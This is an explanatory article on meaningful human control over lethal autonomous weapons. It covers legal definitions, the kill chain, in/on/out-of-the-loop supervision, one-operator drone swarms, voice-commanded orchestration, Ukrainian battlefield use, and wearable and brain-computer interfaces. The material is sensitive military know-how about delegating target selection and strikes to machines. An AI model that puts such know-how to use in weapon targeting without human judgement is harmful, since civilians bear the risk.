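# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons: handheld, wearable and neural command, and the debate over meaningful human control

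## Autonomous weapons and the points at which a person can control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Some naval and air-defence guns have been able to work this way for decades, mainly against incoming missiles. The newer prospect is that one soldier could send out a group of armed machines using a tablet or, some day, a device that reads brain signals. Militaries, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether that soldier would have meaningful control over the force the machines use.

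It is hard to establish how widely armies already use such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress in March, described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) pointed in November to growing reports of testing and deployment. Outsiders can rarely settle the question because, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information often doesn't show how much a human took part in a particular attack.

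### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The United States has kept nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 edition drops the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 edition, but defines an operator as a person.

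States had no common definition until September 2026. That month a Group of Governmental Experts adopted one by consensus in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the core of the definition as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. (Delegations had argued over whether "identify" belonged there, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts.)

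The word "select" causes most of the difficulty. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair put his understanding of the text on record, and the United Nations published an automatic transcript. He said the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. He also distinguished choosing targets from describing them. If officers have spotted six tanks on a certain road and send a weapon against those six, the officers have selected the targets. If they send it to attack tanks in general, and the weapon works out which objects are tanks and which of them to hit, then the weapon selects the targets and falls under the definition, even though people wrote the description. The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

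Some weapons resemble autonomous weapons but leave the choice of target to a person. A remotely piloted drone may automate many tasks, such as holding its course, while its pilot still makes every decision about force. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch towards a target that a human has already identified, so the Congressional Research Service classes it as semi-autonomous.

Nobody decides which person or vehicle sets off a mine, so on a literal reading of the American definition a mine comes close to being an autonomous weapon. The directive lists mines among the things it does not cover, and the CCW has separate rules for them. The reason for the exclusion is that a simple mine reacts to weight or contact, whatever the source, and does not compare what it senses with a description of a target. The difference between mines and some autonomous weapons is small, though.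 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person triggers by "presence, proximity or contact". Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses that phrase, which matches the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. A weapon can also be autonomous without artificial intelligence. For example, a gun that fires at anything moving inside a fence qualifies.

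Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives the examples of Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used, according to journalists, to identify alleged targets in Gaza. People still had to decide on each attack and carry it out. They may have only passed on the software's choice without really deciding, which is a separate and serious problem, and equally serious when a person approves a drone's suggestions.

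### An attack, step by step

An invented case will serve as the running example. One operator holds a tablet while twenty armed drones search a bounded area for one hour. Each drone proposes a target every ten minutes, which makes 120 proposals in all, or one every thirty seconds on average. The numbers are round and describe no real unit, and the case ignores that some drones would be lost or used up during the search.

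Military writers call the steps leading to an attack a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists functions in this sequence that a machine can take over, including tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them and timing the shot. An attack in the invented case can be divided into the following six steps.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
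|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone's camera picks up an object | Decide beforehand where and for how long the drones search |
| Identify | Software classes the object, say as a military truck | Test the software beforehand; check the image during the mission |
| Select | The drone puts this truck forward as a target | Decide beforehand which kinds of target are allowed |
| Approve | The proposal appears on the tablet | Accept it, reject it or ask for another look |
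| Strike | The drone attacks | Abort, while the link and the time allow |
| Assess | Another drone films the result | Judge the damage; pause or end the mission |

An autonomous weapon goes through the same sequence without the fourth step. The person then exercises most of their remaining control before the mission starts, which can be more than it seems.

Human control begins in design, when engineers and the officials who test their work decide what the software will recognise, what the operator will see and whether there is an abort command. The American directive requires a screen that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop the engagement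 or get further input from the operator.

The next point of control is setting limits on the particular mission. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft by the Geneva experts, lists four things that states should restrict: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. The invented case sets the area and the hour. A careful commander might also restrict targets to vehicles and allow the drones no more than five strikes. Unlike live supervision, such limits hold when the radio fails or the operator is looking elsewhere. But they are crude, because they exclude only what somebody thought of in advance.

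American policy relies most heavily on human control at activation. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026), a human must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously without anyone approving individual strikes. The quality of that decision depends on how long the weapon will operate under it. What a commander knows about a road junction at activation is a decent guide five minutes later but may be a poor one after fifty-five.

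Approving each target brings the judgement much closer to the strike, but it requires a working communications link and a person's attention every thirty seconds. One approval can cover more than one object, because the American rules let an operator select a "specific target group".

The last point at which a person can control the weapon is the abort. Under the Geneva draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer that shuts a drone down after an hour would meet that wording even if nobody could stop the drone sooner.

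### In, on and out of the loop

Human control over a weapon is usually described in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage until that person approves the engagement. A person on the loop watches and can stop an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. In the loop, the operator with the tablet would have to make up to 120 decisions to approve or reject an engagement. On the loop, the same operator would need to act only to stop an engagement, and any that the operator did not stop would go ahead.

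Writers do not use the terms consistently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" to mean on the loop, while the Congressional Research Service uses it to mean in the loop. *Warfare* also classifies a sentry gun that a commander can switch off as out of the loop rather than on the loop, because once activated the gun selects and engages targets on its own.

That answer seems to confuse two questions. The gun's autonomy depends on what it does between activation and firing, while a person is on the loop only if they are watching and could stop it in time. The American directive separates the two with its category of "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The entry makes a stronger practical point about the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. Both may allow a person to take control, but people monitor and react far more slowly than the machine does,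 and anyone who cannot veto in time is in effect out of the loop.

The degree of human control can also change during a mission, even though the weapons stay the same. In the invented case, the operator might begin by approving every strike. Twenty minutes in, proposals arrive faster than expected, and the operator taps the screen to change the rule, so that the drones now strike unless the operator objects within ten seconds. Then four drones fly behind a hill and lose contact. If their designers made them hold fire without a link, they do not strike. Otherwise, those four have no human in or on the loop, while the other sixteen still have a supervisor. Human control can also increase, as when a drone that cannot finish its attack within the set limits sends the operator a request for instructions.

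For this reason, a system's label is less informative than the list of modes it permits and the conditions for switching between them. The definitions seem to allow for systems with more than one mode. The American directive applies its rules for autonomous weapons to those with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes". If the chair in Geneva was right that capability determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous, a drone with an autonomous mode is presumably an autonomous weapon even when its operator approves every strike.

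### One operator with many drones, and a swarm

The twenty drones are an example of one-to-many control, in which one operator directs several uncrewed platforms. They are also a swarm if they coordinate and divide tasks among themselves without the operator instructing each one. For example, the operator might mark out a whole area and leave the drones to divide it among themselves and close the gap when one of them drops out. If the operator instead assigns each drone its own strip of ground, the drones are not a swarm.

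Officials and journalists often use "swarm" both for groups of drones controlled by one operator and for drones that coordinate with each other. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast argues that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" describes current technology better. He reserves true battlefield swarming for groups that react collectively to new situations. Drone light shows don't qualify, because their makers program every movement in advance. A salvo in which each drone can change its own route when it meets jamming falls somewhere in between.

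The difference matters for control because an operator who gives each drone its orders can explain why it was in a particular place, while an operator who instructs a swarm may learn only afterwards how the drones divided the work. Swarming does not determine whether a human must approve each strike, since a swarm can organise its own search and still require that approval, and a single drone can attack without it.

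### The rules that any attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The legal question is therefore what the people involved knew, judged and did. Three rules are the most important here.

The rule of distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same in both uses. Fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender are also protected, and recognising them can depend on reading a gesture.

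Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Correctly identifying a target is therefore not enough to decide whether to attack it. A single supply truck may be a lawful target on an empty road but may well not be when it is parked against a full block of flats, even though software would be right to label it "military truck" in both places.

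The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out a strike to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check the target, choose the means and timing with care, and call off the strike if the facts change. Suppose one of the twenty drones has found a rocket launcher beside a road, and a school bus is coming. An operator who sees the bus loses little by waiting a minute for it to pass, and waiting is plainly feasible. If the drones need no approval to strike and nobody is watching, someone would have had to plan for the bus before they took off.

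## Commanding many weapons from one handheld computer

In the hypothetical case of one operator with a tablet and twenty drones, the operator's job depends on how much the software automates. With little automation, the operator would steer one drone by hand and leave the other nineteen on the ground. If the software did much more, the operator could draw a box on a map, describe the targets and wait.

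### Five levels of delegation

The table divides this range into five levels. Real systems often mix them, and an operator may move between levels during one mission.

| Level | What the person specifies | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Every movement of one drone, and the moment of attack | How to keep the drone steady |
| Waypoints | A list of points for each drone to visit | How to fly from one point to the next |
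| Select and order | Which drones should act, and where they should go or what they should do | Each drone's route, and how to avoid collisions |
| Prepared group behaviour | A named pattern, such as a search in strips, and where to apply it | Which drone takes which part, and who fills the gap when one drops out |
| Zone and goal | An area, a time limit, a kind of target and the result wanted | Where to look, which objects fit the description, which drone goes to each and, if the rules allow it, when to strike |

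With waypoints, the operator does not have to steer the drones but still makes most of the decisions and knows where every drone will go. Entering the waypoints is a lot of work, since twenty drones with ten waypoints each need 200. Selecting a group of drones and giving them a single order cuts that work sharply. The method comes from real-time strategy games, in which a player selects a group of soldiers or tanks and clicks where they should go.

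A prepared group behaviour is like a play in team sport. Someone designed the pattern, and ideally tested it, before the mission. The operator can therefore predict the overall shape of the search without knowing where each drone will be.

At the zone-and-goal level, an order can describe a type of target instead of naming particular ones, as in the Geneva chair's example of tanks in general. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reports an example from Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian drone-software company Swarmer. Ten drones go to an area to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment located somewhere in it. Kupriienko calls this a "kill box", a term he takes from NATO doctrine. He says whoever assigns the task has to make sure there are no civilians in the area, just as with rocket artillery.

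The comparison with artillery is partly fair. Rockets hit whatever is at the point where they land, while a drone that recognises tanks might fly over a farmhouse without attacking it. But drones may search for an hour, so what their operator knows about an area has to stay true for much longer than what an artillery crew knows, which has to stay true only while the rockets are in the air.

At this level a person may still approve every strike. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, guest author Richard Drake describes an operator who gives orders such as "orbit and search this area" and then authorises engagements as they come up.

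### From a phone app to military tablets

People have flown drones from phones since at least 2010. Popular Science (2010) described experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants used a smartphone to fly one drone, read an eye chart and find a photograph inside a building.

Krishnan and Ting (2014), in *Drone-Megaddon*, borrowed their controls from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Their Android app showed drones as icons on a map. The user tapped one or more icons and then a destination, and the app sent a short text message with the command, the drone's number and the coordinates. Krishnan and Ting pointed out that players of such games can exceed 300 actions a minute. That rate shows how quickly people can use the controls, but it is little evidence of how quickly they can judge a target, because the game identifies enemy units for its players.

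The paper's title refers to drone swarms, but its equipment list contains one Samsung phone and one small Parrot drone. The app had no way to show that a drone had crashed, so the drone's icon stayed on the map at the last reported position. A prototype with one drone is better evidence of how early people had the idea than of where today's military tablets came from.

ZME Science reported on tests of ATAK, an Android app meant to help soldiers find their way, control drones and order airstrikes from a smartphone. An airstrike ordered this way involves other people, including technicians and a pilot, any of whom might notice a mistake. An order sent directly to an armed drone doesn't pass through anyone else who could catch one.

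Defence Blog reported a British Army trial in which one operator controlled four drones from a tablet by "individual manual taskings". The trial scenarios involved only surveillance, but the unit's commanding officer said the intention was to add precision strike. Participants called the drones a swarm, but the quoted phrase suggests that the operator instructed each one separately, which would mean they were not a swarm in the sense used here.

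### Spoken orders

The Pentagon would like commanders to speak many of the orders they now tap into a screen. On 13 January 2026 it opened a prize competition, worth up to $100 million, for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

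The motive is a shortage of people, since commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains. Speech is also practical in combat because most people talk faster than they type, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, and troops want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

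The Pentagon's sample orders leave very different amounts of judgment to the software. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) quotes one for uncrewed boats, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", which leaves little to interpret. Another, quoted in Breaking Defense, tells vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires the software to work out what counts as a threat. Both orders take a few seconds to say, so a speaker may not notice that the second delegates much more. A menu is slower, but it can make the operator tick a box for each kind of target.

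Some officials also worry about what might happen if generative AI turned speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times and based on anonymous sources. The report said at least two successful bids included OpenAI's technology. Two of the sources said the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting.

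But translation is hard to separate from decision. If the operator in the invented case says "hit the trucks by the bridge" and the map shows two bridges, the software must either prompt the operator to specify one or pick one itself, which would mean choosing the targets.

Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose using a language model to turn a spoken order into a list of commands. The model would ask a short question if the order was ambiguous, or refuse it. The operator would see the list on a phone and would have to tap to confirm any order that moves several drones. The design ensures that commands are in the correct format, and further checks reject destinations outside the permitted area. A wrong destination inside the area would pass these checks, so the operator would have to catch it in the preview. The paper's worked example is a search for a lost hiker, and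 it includes no test results.

The Pentagon's guidance to companies addresses the problem of the crashed drone that stays on the map. According to Breaking Defense, the software must show realistically whether communications are available and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

Nobody outside the competition can yet say how well any entry works. The competition was supposed to last six months, starting with software alone and moving on to live vehicles, with later stages covering "launch to termination". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that on 19 November, ten months after the competition launched, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the competition ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator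 Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload. Neither account mentions a measure of how well operators judged targets.

Descriptions of such systems can easily leave unclear who selects the target, as with an apparently related American test called Swarm Forge. In the Pentagon's video of the test on 8 January, a leader drone and three expendable followers struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both statements could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the leader drone then recognised them. If the leader drone selected the tanks itself, the group was much closer to an autonomous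 weapon.

### What forces use today

Ukraine has some combat experience with drones that coordinate using Swarmer's software. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a typical deployment of one scout and two bombers, which may each carry up to 25 small bombs. The three drones have a crew of three people, an operator, a planner and a navigator. Such missions used to take nine people, according to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*.

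The operator sets a zone, orders strikes on targets that appear in the scout's video, and can abort the mission. The software times each bomber's attack according to its distance from the target, its battery level and its remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. A person therefore approves the target, while the software does much of the assessment between one bomb and the next. If the target is a group of soldiers, the first bomb may leave some of them wounded. The law then protects them, but somebody would have to notice that they are wounded before the next bomb falls. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a restriction meant to limit enemy interference.

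Kupriienko has said that a human can step in when something goes wrong with a single drone, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". That seems to contradict the abort command. He may mean that nobody can correct one drone's mistake while the swarm is working, in which case an operator could still call off the whole mission.

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, divides the pilot's time differently. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Route-planning software handles the journey for up to five bombers, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. If lining up took three minutes, five strikes would need fifteen minutes of the pilot's attention during a round trip of more than fifty. The pilot can give each strike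 full attention, but the bombers have to attack one after another.

Andrii Chulyk, chief executive of Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian company, told the Ukrainian press that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. The company sells modules that let a small drone fly to an observation point, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and come back. The operator only has to turn the camera, so one person can run several drones.

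Cost is one reason to keep a pilot for each attack drone. Chulyk estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-flying drone that can lock on to a target. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells add-on modules, would rather add target lock to cheap drones, which he says makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. Both men recommend their own companies' products, and Euromaidan Press gives no independent figures to settle the argument.

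### Claims of hundreds

Swarmer puts the maximum for one swarm at 690 drones, but *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports successful tests with only up to 25, with a test of 100 in preparation. According to Kryzhanivska, in spring 2026 the company was still working to get its system into operational use on small attack drones, starting with groups of ten or more. The maker of the tablet system in the British trial said it was testing 50.

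Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's committee on national security, said that one operator might be running hundreds of drones at the front as early as 2026. Under his plan, described in dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*, drones would patrol the ground between the two armies, record movement, detect targets and pass on what they found, then return to base stations to charge. A person would stay in the decision-making loop. The plan is mainly for surveillance, so it is weak evidence that one person could direct hundreds of strikes. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reported that the ability for one pilot to fly several interceptor drones was still being developed in April.

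Claims about China warrant even more caution. Robert Tollast of RUSI notes that scenarios in which clouds of Chinese drones attack Taiwan are sometimes based on drone light shows, which are not evidence of what a commander could direct in battle.

Tollast says one operator can technically control 100 drones today, and notes that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 from one ground station in 2015. But he judges that forces in Ukraine have not used swarms "on any meaningful scale". *Drone Swarms Go to War*, by contrast, calls swarms "a battlefield staple" there.

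Tollast's judgement seems more accurate. Kupriienko, who has a commercial interest in saying otherwise, concedes that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. His company's technology has reportedly been used in more than 100,000 combat missions, but that figure does not show how many involved several drones coordinating. Some drones in Ukraine fight in groups of three and divide the attack among themselves. Groups of dozens or hundreds exist so far only in tests and plans.

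The numbers also measure different abilities. Kupriienko argues that people can coordinate with only a few others at once while computers can manage hundreds, and he is surely right about avoiding collisions or sharing out work. But the number of possible strikes one person can judge depends on human attention.

### A small order and a large picture

Even an operator with unlimited attention would need to see what the drones are doing. Suppose the order to the twenty drones lists the corners of the search area, the one-hour limit, the permitted kinds of target and a maximum of five strikes. As text, this might take about a kilobyte. If each drone sends back modest-quality video at 2 megabits a second, the twenty feeds need 40 megabits a second, so one second of video from all twenty contains as much data as 5,000 such orders.

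On a poor radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second, the order would take less than a tenth of a second to send, while one second of video from all twenty drones would take nearly seven minutes. High-definition video would take even longer, since Krishnan and Ting estimate that each feed needs roughly 8 to 12 megabits a second, or 160 to 240 for all twenty. They therefore want each drone to recognise objects with its own computer and send back little more than a marked image.

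Arguably, the operator doesn't need to watch twenty feeds at once, each about the size of a large postage stamp on a ten-inch tablet. Each proposal could instead come with a ten-second clip. With a proposal every thirty seconds, the clips would average less than 0.7 megabits a second, a sixtieth of what the twenty feeds would need. A decent link can carry that, but on the poor link each clip would take 200 seconds to arrive, and six more proposals would be waiting by then.

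A 200-kilobyte still image would take 16 seconds to send, which is fast enough. But a still of a rocket launcher would not show a school bus approaching from outside the frame. The software also selects which moment to send, and if it has interpreted the scene wrongly, it may leave out what would have changed the operator's mind.

A small device can send a lethal order far more easily than it can show a person the information needed to judge that order. Approving the order takes even less data, only a few bytes. When the link degrades, the operator therefore loses the picture long before losing the ability to approve, and the system may still appear to be working normally.

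Existing systems deal with the problem partly by keeping groups small and distances short. Swarmer's usual group needs video from only one scout. Tollast writes that high-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, which makes relays on other drones or on the ground critical. Newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more, and most drone engagements in Ukraine happen well within that range.

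### What "single" leaves out

Krishnan and Ting come closest to proposing that one person command a group of drones through a single handheld computer. Their reference device is an ordinary Android phone, but it would depend on a mobile or satellite network, a cloud hub that forwards its commands, a larger language model in the cloud for complicated orders, and a computer aboard every drone. In its announcement, the Pentagon asks for software and ways of giving orders, but does not require that everything run on one device. In both cases, "single" describes where the person gives orders, and the system needs much more equipment to carry them out.

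Commanding drones from a handheld computer also takes many people besides the operator. Tollast warns that counting only drone operators is misleading, because each one is supported by drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. Drake says that older types of drone can need up to 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. He expects one-to-many control to reduce the number of operators, and the drop from nine people to three with Swarmer's software supports this.

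Launching is harder to automate. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told reporters that automated launch from ground robots takes more people. In the invented case, if two soldiers needed ten minutes to prepare one armed drone, preparing all twenty would take them more than three hours. Ten pairs could do it in twenty minutes, but that would mean twenty soldiers supporting the one with the tablet.

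One-to-many control mainly reduces the number of pilots a unit needs, and a pilot usually looks at the target before striking it. The drivers and mechanics who remain do not look at targets, so a unit could stay fairly large while the number of people who see what it attacks falls to one. This could have political effects beyond the unit.

That one person also depends on other people's earlier work. Kupriienko's rule is that whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are present. This requires someone to have watched the area, drawn its boundary correctly and passed on recent information. The operator cannot check most of this from a tablet, and if the boundary includes an inhabited street, the error goes to all twenty drones.

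## Wearable and brain-computer interfaces

A tablet occupies at least one of a soldier's hands, and both eyes while the soldier reads it. Wearable interfaces free the hands by moving the screen onto the body, or by replacing taps with gestures and glances. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn measured brain activity into commands or return signals to the brain, could in principle remove the need to move. With any of these interfaces, the operator of the twenty drones would still receive a proposal every thirty seconds.

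### Wrists, gestures and headsets

The smallest change from a handheld device is to strap a phone to the chest or wrist, as soldiers who use ATAK often do. The phone senses taps the same way, so commands are as quick and accurate as before, but the wearer sees a smaller picture. A six-inch screen has a little over a third of the area of a ten-inch screen, and a two-inch watch has a twenty-fifth. A watch can show that a drone has found a truck, but it can hardly show whether someone is standing beside it.

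Gesture control uses a camera, or motion sensors in a glove, to follow the hand. Muscle sensing uses electrodes in an armband on the forearm to pick up the electrical activity that makes the fingers move, so it can detect a pinch that a camera would miss. In both cases, software compares the signal with recorded examples and issues the command that fits best, usually within a fraction of a second. Muscle sensing is less accurate when the armband slips or the wearer sweats, and a soldier who is climbing or firing a rifle uses the same muscles. Consumers have been able to buy such armbands for about a decade, but the technology is still used much more by consumers and laboratories than by militaries.

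Since the 1980s, crews of the American Apache helicopter have worn headsets that let them aim its gun by turning their heads. Eye tracking uses a small camera to work out where the wearer is looking, typically to within about one degree, or one centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. The eyes reach a target faster than a hand can. But people look at things to find out what they are, so if looking were enough to select a target, an operator checking a school bus would select it. Designers call this the "Midas touch" problem and usually deal with it by requiring a long stare or a separate button press.

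Touch feedback, for example from a vibrating belt or wristband, carries signals from the system to the operator. Vibrations can indicate which drone needs attention or what the system has interpreted a command as, though they cannot show a target. Feedback about the interpreted command becomes important when the command comes from the brain.

### Signals read through the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp that large numbers of nerve cells produce together. It needs no surgery, but the signal is weak. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, note that electrical activity from muscles interferes with it, which is a problem for anyone who has to run or shout. Dry electrodes are more practical in the field than gel electrodes, but they tend to be noisy. Iacopi and Mohammed, in *Wearable EEG sensor with Epitaxial Graphene*, describe a graphene sensor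 intended to solve the noise problem.

The Australian Army tested brain control in 2022 at a training area in Canberra. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Brain waves control robot dog's moves* (2022), two soldiers directed a four-legged robot while wearing HoloLenses, commercial headsets that overlay images on the wearer's view. The headset displayed flickering lights. When a soldier concentrated on one, a sensor detected the corresponding brainwaves, a circuit amplified them, and a decoder translated them into a command for the robot. Such systems work because the visual part of the brain takes up the rhythm of a flicker a person attends to, so each light can flicker at a different rate to represent a different command.

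The University of Technology Sydney (2023), which developed the technology with the army, describes it as operating machines "solely through thought-control". This overstates what the system does, because the soldier picked commands from a menu by paying attention to a light. The soldier didn't have to form a thought such as "go left", which the decoder could not have read anyway. The method is easy to learn, though, and one of the soldiers, Sergeant Robinson, said it took "a couple of sessions".

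Motor imagery comes closer to what most people mean by thought control. Imagining a hand movement changes the brain's rhythms over the area that controls movement, and the change differs between the left hand and the right. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, researchers have used these changes to fly a real quadcopter in three dimensions. Users controlled one dimension by imagining moving the left or right hand, and another by imagining moving both hands or by resting. Flying is harder than moving a cursor in separate trials, because the user often has to keep sending commands without a cue. The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon's wild plan for mind controlled drones* reports that 16 people in EEG headsets raced drones along a ten-yard indoor course at the University of Florida in April 2016.

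Work on groups of drones has mostly stayed in the laboratory. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control*, recorded EEG in a swarm simulator while people used visual imagery, or mental picturing, for four scenarios. Lee and Ahn (2020), in *Design of an EEG-based Drone Swarm Control System using Endogenous BCI Paradigms*, added imagined movement and imagined speech, and tested whether software could tell the signals apart. Both teams concluded that controlling a swarm this way is feasible. Sorting brain signals into a few categories is a necessary step, but supervising armed drones outdoors would require much more.

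A few categories might still be enough if each one triggered a prepared group behaviour. As its title suggests, *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (2022) describes controlling a complex robot swarm with a simple brain signal. In principle, ten yes-or-no answers can select one of 1,024 stored behaviours.

In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme to get better brain signals without surgery. It wanted an interface that healthy soldiers could wear and that could both read from the brain and write to it. The intended uses included controlling drone swarms. The programme is much stronger evidence that the American military wants such an interface than that it has one.

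Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, writes that countries such as the United States and China are already field-testing brain-computer interfaces. "Field test" is a broad term, however. The Australian demonstration, for example, took place outdoors with serving soldiers and involved steering one robot.

### Implants and simulated aircraft

Electrodes inside the skull are closer to the nerve cells and can pick up much more detailed signals. Implanting them requires brain surgery, so the volunteers have mostly been people with paralysis, who stand to gain the most.

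In February 2015 DARPA announced that Jan Scheuermann, who is quadriplegic, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter using an implant. Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) reported a claim by Justin Sanchez, who ran the agency's biological technology office, that brain signals could now command "three simultaneous types of aircraft". Other accounts are more modest. Warrior Maven, quoting a DARPA spokesman, reports that the trials ran in Pittsburgh from June 2016 to January 2017 with one volunteer, Nathan Copeland. He steered a simulated lead aircraft while keeping two others in formation, and he never flew a real drone. If the two others mainly followed the leader, he was making roughly the same steering decisions as a pilot flying one aircraft.

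The more novel part of the Pittsburgh work was the return signal, which Sanchez said could carry information from the aircraft directly to the user's brain. According to the 311 Institute's *Neural implants let military pilots control three jets at once*, a secondary account, Copeland felt a tingling in his hand when the plane needed to turn. This sensation gives a pilot a direction but no view of a target.

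Later studies improved the engineering but came no closer to combat use. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three people with implants used an ordinary tablet through a system that turned their brain signals into wireless mouse input. They browsed the web, sent messages and played a piano app. Somebody with such an implant could presumably also tap "approve" on a drone operator's screen. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a person with paralysis flew a quadcopter in a computer game by attempting finger movements, which the interface decoded.

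Implants also complicate surrender, because a soldier can drop a tablet but not an electrode in the brain. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that an enemy might not know whether a prisoner or wounded soldier could still be sending data or even launching a strike, and might be less willing to spare anyone suspected of having an implant. They suggest an off switch, an explicit declaration by the soldier, and some way for the other side to check that the device has stopped transmitting. They concede that this check would be the hardest of the three, for security reasons.

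### How much one selection carries

Researchers compare brain-computer interfaces by the information in each selection. Suppose a person chooses among N equally likely options, the decoder is right with probability P, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other options. The information per selection, in bits, is then

B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information an error-free selection would carry, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. With four options and 90 per cent accuracy, B = 2 − 0.14 − 0.49, or about 1.37 bits. One selection every three seconds gives about 27 bits a minute.

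To pick one of twenty drones from menus of four, the operator would need three selections, because two can distinguish only sixteen drones. At three seconds and 90 per cent accuracy per selection, this takes nine seconds, and the chance that all three are right is 73 per cent. An operator who taps the right icon on a screen in one second conveys information almost ten times as fast.

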